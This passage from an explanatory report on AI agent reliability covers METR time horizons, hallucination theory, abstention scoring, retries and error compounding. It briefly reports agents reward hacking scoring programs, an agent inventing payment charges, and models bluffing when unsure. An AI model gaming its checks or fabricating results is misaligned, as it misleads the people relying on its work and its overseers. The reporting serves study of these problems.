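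People work to close such a gap because closing it makes AI's other abilities more useful. Mollick borrows the term *reverse salient* from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. When someone solved it, the whole system advanced. Mollick thinks the same happened with slide decks in late 2025. Models could already read a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, and models could suddenly use their existing skills to make attractive presentations. Mollick expects more jumps like this, with little warning, and advises people to track these bottlenecks rather than benchmark scores.

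Mollick is less optimistic than this suggests. He doubts a bolder argument by Tomas Pueyo, who reasons that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's keeps growing, so AI could remain bad at running a vending machine compared with its other skills and still become better at it than any person. Mollick is skeptical partly because models do not permanently learn from new tasks, which may prove hard to fix. He also notes that some bottlenecks don't depend on ability. A clinical trial needs patients, who take time to recruit and monitor, however quickly AI proposes drugs. And so far, he writes, each sudden advance has left new gaps where people are needed.

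The slide example also differs from the weaknesses at issue here because drawing slides was a separate component that Google could replace with a better one. An agent's inconsistency can affect everything it does, so there may be no single part to replace. One possible exception is the ability to recognize its own failures, which the Princeton team found was barely better than chance even in its most accurate agent. If agents could tell which of their results were wrong, they could pass those cases to people, and a great deal of work would become easier to automate at once, even if the agents made as many mistakes as before. Mollick's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a large effect from such a repair, but little basis for predicting when one will come.

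### A shortage of long tasks

METR's measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most to the extrapolation. None of the 228 tasks in the January suite was longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 analysis, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks labelled as longest are probably shorter than their labels, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to end up in that group.

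The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding the tasks METR had made public lowered the figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates too.

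Agents also sometimes *reward hack*, or exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches the runs for this, with software and by hand, and several reviewers decide which successes to disallow. In January it also repaired or removed some tasks that were easy to game. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of the reviewers' decisions can noticeably change the estimate for a top model.

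These problems affect the horizon estimates more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about four months. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

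Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. An agent can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth since 2023 probably came easily for this reason. But growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later.

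### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Real work is messier than METR's tasks, but the optimists have a good answer. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. METR has since found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. If messiness cuts agents' time horizon to a tenth without changing its growth rate, it delays automation by about a year at the current pace.

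Familiarity with the work matters in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make real repairs to METR's own software, and that the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. An eight-hour task by METR's measure might therefore take an experienced employee between half an hour and an hour and a half.

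Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the idea that AI merely lags on real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their employees gave to AI. According to Faisal's account, Naam puts the 80% horizon on these tasks, after an adjustment, at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations based on METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap alone would equal only about a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October.

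Four months at one company is a short record, though, and an 80% horizon is easily distorted when nobody has vetted the requests. If a fifth of them are impossible or too vague to carry out, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum. His comparison figures are also time horizons converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not METR measurements.

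Other evidence gives his argument some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also found models weaker at judgment than at coding.

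AI clearly does worse on real work than on tidy tests, but it is still unsettled whether its progress there is also slower. Naam's data suggest that it is, while the sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is catching up very quickly on at least some real work.

### Whether higher reliability follows the same trend

The table below compares METR's 80% and 50% horizons. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March analysis, which used the newer set of tasks.

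| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | about 10 |

METR bases its expectation that horizons at still higher success rates will follow a similar trend on the years in which the 50% and 80% horizons grew together. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. The two should keep doubling together if β is the same for every model, because the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β) and would then always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon. METR's March analysis gives some support to that assumption. Of the curves it compared, the one with a single β for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

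However, the table seems to show the gap between the two horizons widening. Some commenters on *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that 80% horizons had gone back to growing more slowly while 50% horizons rose sharply. If that continued, AI would keep attempting longer tasks without becoming reliable at them. Cotra similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

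METR's analysis suggests that the widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes partly from the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons returned to a little over four, about the same as for o3.

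This restores the trend at 80%, but only by excluding the failures that most worry pessimists. An agent that sometimes fails a five-minute task is unreliable, even if it can sometimes complete much longer ones. METR also tried a version of the curve in which no agent can succeed more than 99.5% of the time, even on trivial tasks. Under that assumption, the 50% horizon could double every few months forever and the agent would still never reach 99.9% on any task. METR chose the 99.5% cap with human error rates in mind, citing research in which people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 tries.

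## The view that these weaknesses may last but can be managed

Firms already depend on workers who sometimes fail trivial tasks. A bank has a second clerk approve large transfers, and a newspaper has an editor read each article before printing it. People who hold the third view expect firms to handle AI in much the same way, even if models never become fully reliable. A model's flaw would then limit automation only where nobody can check the work, or where checking costs more than the AI saves. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if nobody can eliminate models' false statements, the goal should be to reduce them and manage the rest.

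The comparison with people has limits. A clerk who is unsure about a transfer can ask a colleague, and two clerks who review the same form tend to make different mistakes. A model that can't tell when it is wrong won't ask for help, and a second copy may repeat the first one's mistake. The case that these weaknesses can be managed depends on how well models can recognize doubtful answers and how often a second attempt or an outside check catches an error.

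### Why training on text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of a model's training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the result is called a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

Their argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognizing them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods, then uses the base model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

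rate of false statements in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (error rate at sorting) − (two corrections).

One correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The other is small when the base model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because, if scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training can easily make that change.

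No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can know only the birthdays it has read. For facts like these, a base model's rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contained an earlier version of this result, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know".

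The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the last 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, roughly one in five of the next birds will probably be of a species not yet in the notebook. The full bound also subtracts a few small terms, which come to about 2 percentage points for birthdays with 100 million training examples. That lowers the 20% to 18%, minus any miscalibration. The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, so real base models may well do worse.

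But people mostly use post-trained models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. That system would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, but an assistant doesn't need to do that.

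### Why models keep guessing after post-training

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model should always guess. If it guesses someone's birthday at random, for example, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, but it has no chance if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its scoring guide might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up training them to bluff, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main tests reward guessing.

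Their remedy is to change the main tests. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a stated threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. At 95% it would expect to gain half a point and should answer. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the test becomes an ordinary exam.

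Because the question states the threshold, the same model can be cautious about drug doses and guess freely in a pub quiz. Testers can also raise the threshold and check whether the error rate falls as it should.

One influential ranking now partly discourages guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for a refusal. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold still far too low for a hospital or a law firm. But the firm counts the result toward its general index of AI ability, so a developer who wants to lead the index now has a reason to teach its model to abstain.

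Google's Gemini 4 Argon benefited from this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly on an earlier version of the test, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But Argon answered only about 7.5% incorrectly, compared with about 19% for Astra, and their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. They also tied on the general index. Nobody outside Google knows whether the scoring influenced Argon's training, but the result fits the argument that models hallucinate partly because tests reward it.

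### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination can never be eliminated. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct answers, where a computer could in principle calculate both. It proves that no model can learn every such function, so a model used for every kind of problem must sometimes be wrong.

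Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. Imagine a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions, and then invent the correct answers. For the first question, choose an answer that the first model doesn't give. For the second, choose one that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. The 50th model is then wrong on the 50th question and every later one. So every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many questions, regardless of its design or training data.

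*A comprehensive taxonomy* states, as a corollary of Xu and colleagues' theorem, that a model cannot prevent its own hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an argument that reduces the detection of a model's own hallucinations to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

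None of this shows how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates the impossibility theorem in a stronger form, then proves that the probability of hallucination can still be made as small as desired with enough good training data. The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can, even taken together, come up extremely rarely. For example, if each extra character made a question half as likely, questions longer than 20 characters would come up about once in a million, even though there are infinitely many of them.

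Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm. That seems right, but their theorem gives developers little reassurance. It makes no assumptions about the structure of language or facts that would help a model infer answers it has never read, so it could require far more data than exists.

The impossibility theorems also assume that the model must answer. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, a model that always gives that answer never hallucinates, and the diagonal argument no longer works. Giving a model a search tool doesn't avoid the theorems, because a model with a fixed database is still a computer program, but search can greatly reduce errors on real questions. A forecaster can therefore accept these theorems and still expect hallucination to become rare.

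### Fewer errors in exchange for fewer answers

Abstention lets a firm reduce an AI system's errors by leaving some cases unanswered. Suppose a system processes 1,000 insurance claims and would get 100 of them wrong. If it flags exactly those 100 for staff, it makes no errors on the rest and staff handle a tenth of the claims. If it flags 200 claims that include 80 of the errors, it makes 20 mistakes in the 800 it handles, or 2.5%. If it flags 200 at random, its error rate on the rest is still about 10%.

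The trade therefore depends on whether the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Agents on the Princeton dashboard could barely do this, but results on simple factual questions look more promising. The table shows what three models did on the current version of the Artificial Analysis test. The figures are derived from the accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

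| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or answered only in part | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, but about one in five of its full answers is false. Argon's answers are far more trustworthy, though it fully answers only half of the questions. Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest with no penalty, and Carbon scores highest with the test's own penalty of 1 point. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would score about 29, Carbon about 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 about −90. That last comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models about such a penalty, and they might have answered more cautiously otherwise.

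Artificial Analysis publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 50% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a false one half the time. The published rates are 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so the 4.2% that Voss reported for Carbon probably belongs to Argon.

A model can also get a low rate by answering very few questions. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Argon's was 15% on the old version of the test and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

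Even so, progress over the past year has been fast, which counts against the view that hallucination is a fixed weakness. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon now scores 54 on a newer version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

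Not every new model is more careful, however. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If the model had some internal sign of doubt in those cases, developers may be able to train it to admit the doubt, which should be easier than teaching it every missing fact.

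### What looking things up can fix

An assistant that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 with web search got 95.1% right, close to the most that the test's own errors allow. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite that result as a reason to build a harder test. Each of their test's 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming opens a conversation in which another model asks follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up and reads the sources.

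Search cut the hallucination rate of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, from about 60% to about 30%. The remaining hallucinations were often invented details attributed to real sources. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

The models are about a year old, so the 30% is probably out of date. The type of error still matters for managing hallucination, because checking that the source exists won't catch it. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a made-up answer over "I don't know".

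### Retries and the tasks that always fail

When an agent is doing a task rather than answering a question, the simplest remedy is to try again. With a perfect checker and independent failures, an agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding within k attempts, so one that succeeds half the time would reach 94% in four attempts.

METR's results for GPT-5 show why real agents gain less from retries. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and retries don't help with the third it always failed. The table assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks and that a perfect checker picks out any successful attempt.

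| Attempts | If all tasks had a 50% chance | With GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% |

GPT-5's success rate levels off at about two thirds, however many times it tries. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because METR ran each task only six times. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs more than half the time, so some of the tasks GPT-5 never completed may be very hard for it rather than impossible.

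Other agents show the same pattern as GPT-5. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This pattern makes agents more consistent than they would be if their runs were independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, an agent's ordinary 50% horizon was only about 2.3 times as long as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. With independent runs and a curve like GPT-5's, it would be about eight times as long.

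Retries also become risky when the checker is imperfect. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad results, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. On tasks where the agent is right half the time, about 91% of the accepted results are good. On tasks where it is right a tenth of the time, only about 53% are. On tasks it can never do, every accepted result is bad, and there is a 34% chance that one gets through within four attempts. A firm would do better to stop after a few rejections and give the task to a person. This is another form of abstention, and it uses the checker's rejections to help identify tasks the agent may be unable to do, since the agent's own confidence isn't yet a reliable enough guide.

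### Voting and shared mistakes

If no checker is available, a firm can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right about 94% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time.

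When a model gets a question wrong every time, a different method helps more than taking a vote among repeated attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3, so no vote could have produced the correct answer, 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

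Disagreement between answers can still be a useful warning. Any user who saw the three different birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai would have known not to trust them. Researchers already use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations. The method works best for facts that a model can't infer from a pattern, and it misses any error that the model repeats each time.

This limits how much voting can help the best models in particular. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* were nearly the same on every try, so asking it again would hardly help. A different model might not do better, since most of the models in that exam failed the same variant of one spatial question. Two models trained on much of the same text are less independent than two clerks who went to different schools, so a firm that uses one model to check another should test whether they make the same mistakes.

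### Proofs that a computer checks

Managing unreliable AI has worked best in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the new proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

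A model can hallucinate in this setting without spoiling the result. If it invents a theorem or misuses a definition, Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model tries again. Without checking, if each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right, about 30 would probably have been wrong. With the checker, a lower success rate makes the work slower and more expensive, but the finished proof is just as sound.

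People still have to check that the final statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But that statement and the definitions behind it are much shorter than 13 million lines, so checking them takes far less effort than producing the proof.

The method also improves quickly as models do. The first attempt used dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November, a thousand agents running an early version of that model had reproduced the feat. Anthropic said the reproduction took 30 hours. Forecasts of when this work would be automated would have been far too pessimistic if they were based on how often a model gets a single step wrong.

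### Work without such a checker

Few jobs have anything like Lean. Software comes close, since programmers can write tests, but tests cover only what someone thought to test. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An agent that retries until its code passes the tests may therefore deliver code that a programmer would reject for other reasons.

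In law, medicine and research, a program can easily confirm that a source exists, but confirming that the source supports the claim is harder. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from research answers, which took them around 10 hours. The students agreed about 93% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, so people are imperfect checkers too. An automatic judge agreed with the students' joint verdict 88% of the time. That is good enough to catch many errors, but probably not to file a brief or treat a patient without someone reading the result.

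For other work, the evidence of which answer is best comes too late to help. A manager who gets four different AI recommendations about whom to hire can't test them that afternoon. It may take a year to see how the hire works out, and that will depend on much besides the recommendation. Voting could show that the four recommendations disagree, but not which one is right.

Some actions can't be undone. The *CoworkerBench* agent that offered a television slot too early could not withdraw the offer by running again. A firm can manage that risk by letting the agent draft anything but requiring approval before it sends an offer or deletes a file. This works well if such actions are a small part of the job, but if they make up most of it, a person has to approve nearly everything.

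People don't always check AI's work, even when checking is easy. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in about a minute whether a case is real, yet AI-invented citations keep turning up in US court cases. The people who filed them used AI without managing its errors, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that firms will wait for reliable models or good checks before they hand over the work.

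## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent that works without anyone checking its output has to be right nearly every time. METR's headline time horizons measure the length of tasks that an agent gets right half the time, so forecasters need to know how much progress it would take to get from one level of reliability to the other. Optimists think it will take a few model generations, while pessimists doubt that the gap will close. The pessimists' oldest argument is that errors multiply as a task gets longer.

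### The argument that long outputs are doomed

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta and New York University, was arguing by 2023 that this method cannot produce long correct answers. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

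P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun concludes on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter of the argument, who gives an example from chess. A model writing about a game may wrongly state that the queen was captured. It then continues as if that were true, which takes it further from anything in its training text, and it soon suggests nonsensical moves.

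The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three of them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last is the weakest because, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out, a model that reasons step by step can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written down, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

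The result is very different if an agent can always recover from its errors. Suppose that at each step, an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of slipping, and an agent that has slipped has a 20% chance of getting back on track. In the long run, the agent is on track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing which of the two models better describes systems that work with a checker, but reports no results.

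*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a few key tokens rather than occurring at a uniform rate. If a 1,000-token answer has only 20 places where the model might go wrong, and the chance of an error at each is 1%, the answer is correct 82% of the time. This explains why models can write several coherent pages. The concentration of errors helps less with long tasks, because a longer task usually has more key decisions.

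### How many mistakes agents repair

Agents repair many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and office software. The agents fixed 725 of their 1,403 errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. Agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks but only 33% on web tasks, which a different model performed.

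Errors that leave no visible trace are much harder to repair. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models on long tasks that often involved several applications. The decisive error went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. In one case, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

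The team then restarted each agent partway through its own failed runs. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these starting points and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Agents did a little better when told that an error existed, and the improvement was nearly three times as large when they were told where the error was. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and when the restart came 25 steps after the error, none of the six models recovered without a hint.

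These recovery rates are low partly because the team studied only failed runs. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from the beginning. The sample excludes any errors it repaired in those successful runs, so the rates describe errors that were harder to repair.

Together, the two studies suggest modifying LeCun's formula so that e counts only the errors an agent never repairs. Under this version, an agent that repairs half its errors can handle tasks about twice as long as one that repairs none, but the remaining errors still compound.

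The same arithmetic also supports the optimists' case. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. With 99% accuracy per step and no way to correct errors, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. LeCun's formula shows that errors compound, but it doesn't imply that the error rate e will stop falling.

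### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. The *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate for every minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then falls by half over each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon, T50, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

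S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

horizon(p) = T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

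METR reported a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for the best agents in November 2026. For an agent at that level, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 40/69 hours, or 35 minutes. The 99% horizon has to double 6.1 times to reach 40 hours, because 2^6.1 is about 69. If horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, that takes 22 months.

At the current pace, the 69-fold gap would close in 22 months. The pace of progress matters as much as the size of the gap, because closing it would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that METR originally measured. Reaching 99.9% would take another 3.3 doublings, or one more year at the current pace.

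Ord's model also gives a rough idea of how far e has fallen. METR's 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 40 hours, which under the model means that fatal errors per hour of human work became roughly 72,000 times rarer. LeCun could reply that tools and training in step-by-step reasoning amount to the redesign he asked for. Even so, the problem was much more fixable than he suggested in his slides.

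The evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive at best. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve did, and he preferred his because it was simpler. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of about a quarter, and his model predicts about a third, but the difference was within the margin of error.

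People fitted the model much less well. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than a fifth of those that take 12 hours. If their chance of failing in each minute had been constant, they would have completed only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord's text gives this figure as 6.25%, which understates his point. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern may appear only because the graph combines people of different ability.

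### The same gap on METR's curve

METR's curve can be turned around in the same way to give the horizon at any success rate:

horizon(p) = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons therefore determines β, which determines the 99% horizon. If the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon, β is 1 and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is 1/6 of the 50% horizon, β is 0.77 and the 99% horizon is about 1/380 of the 50% horizon. The table shows the horizons these ratios give for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

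| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings to reach 40 hours at 99% | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 |
| METR's, ratio of 4 | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 6.6 | 24 |
| METR's, ratio of 6 | 6.7 hours | 6 minutes | 8.6 | 31 |

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of about 10, which would make the 99% horizon just over a minute and the wait 40 months. But METR found that much of that ratio came from a few failures on very short tasks.

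All of these 99% figures extrapolate beyond the data. The curves get their shape mainly from tasks on which agents succeed some of the time, and the formula extends that shape to tasks on which they almost never fail. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore have a large effect on the 99% figures. In one variant that METR tried, which assumes that no agent can exceed 99.5% success even on trivial tasks, the 99% horizon in the second row falls from 24 minutes to about 12, while the 50% horizon hardly changes.

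The curves may also be too pessimistic. If METR has labelled a task as taking ten minutes when it takes an hour, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task. METR estimated in March 2026 that correcting for such mistakes might lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. The effect on 99% horizons could well be larger, since a few apparent failures on easy tasks affect those horizons more.

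### Whether agents become safer as they go

Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he adopted a new analysis that used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the overall scale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an aging machine. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model in METR's data, typically around 0.6, and it had barely changed as models improved. For people it was about 0.37.

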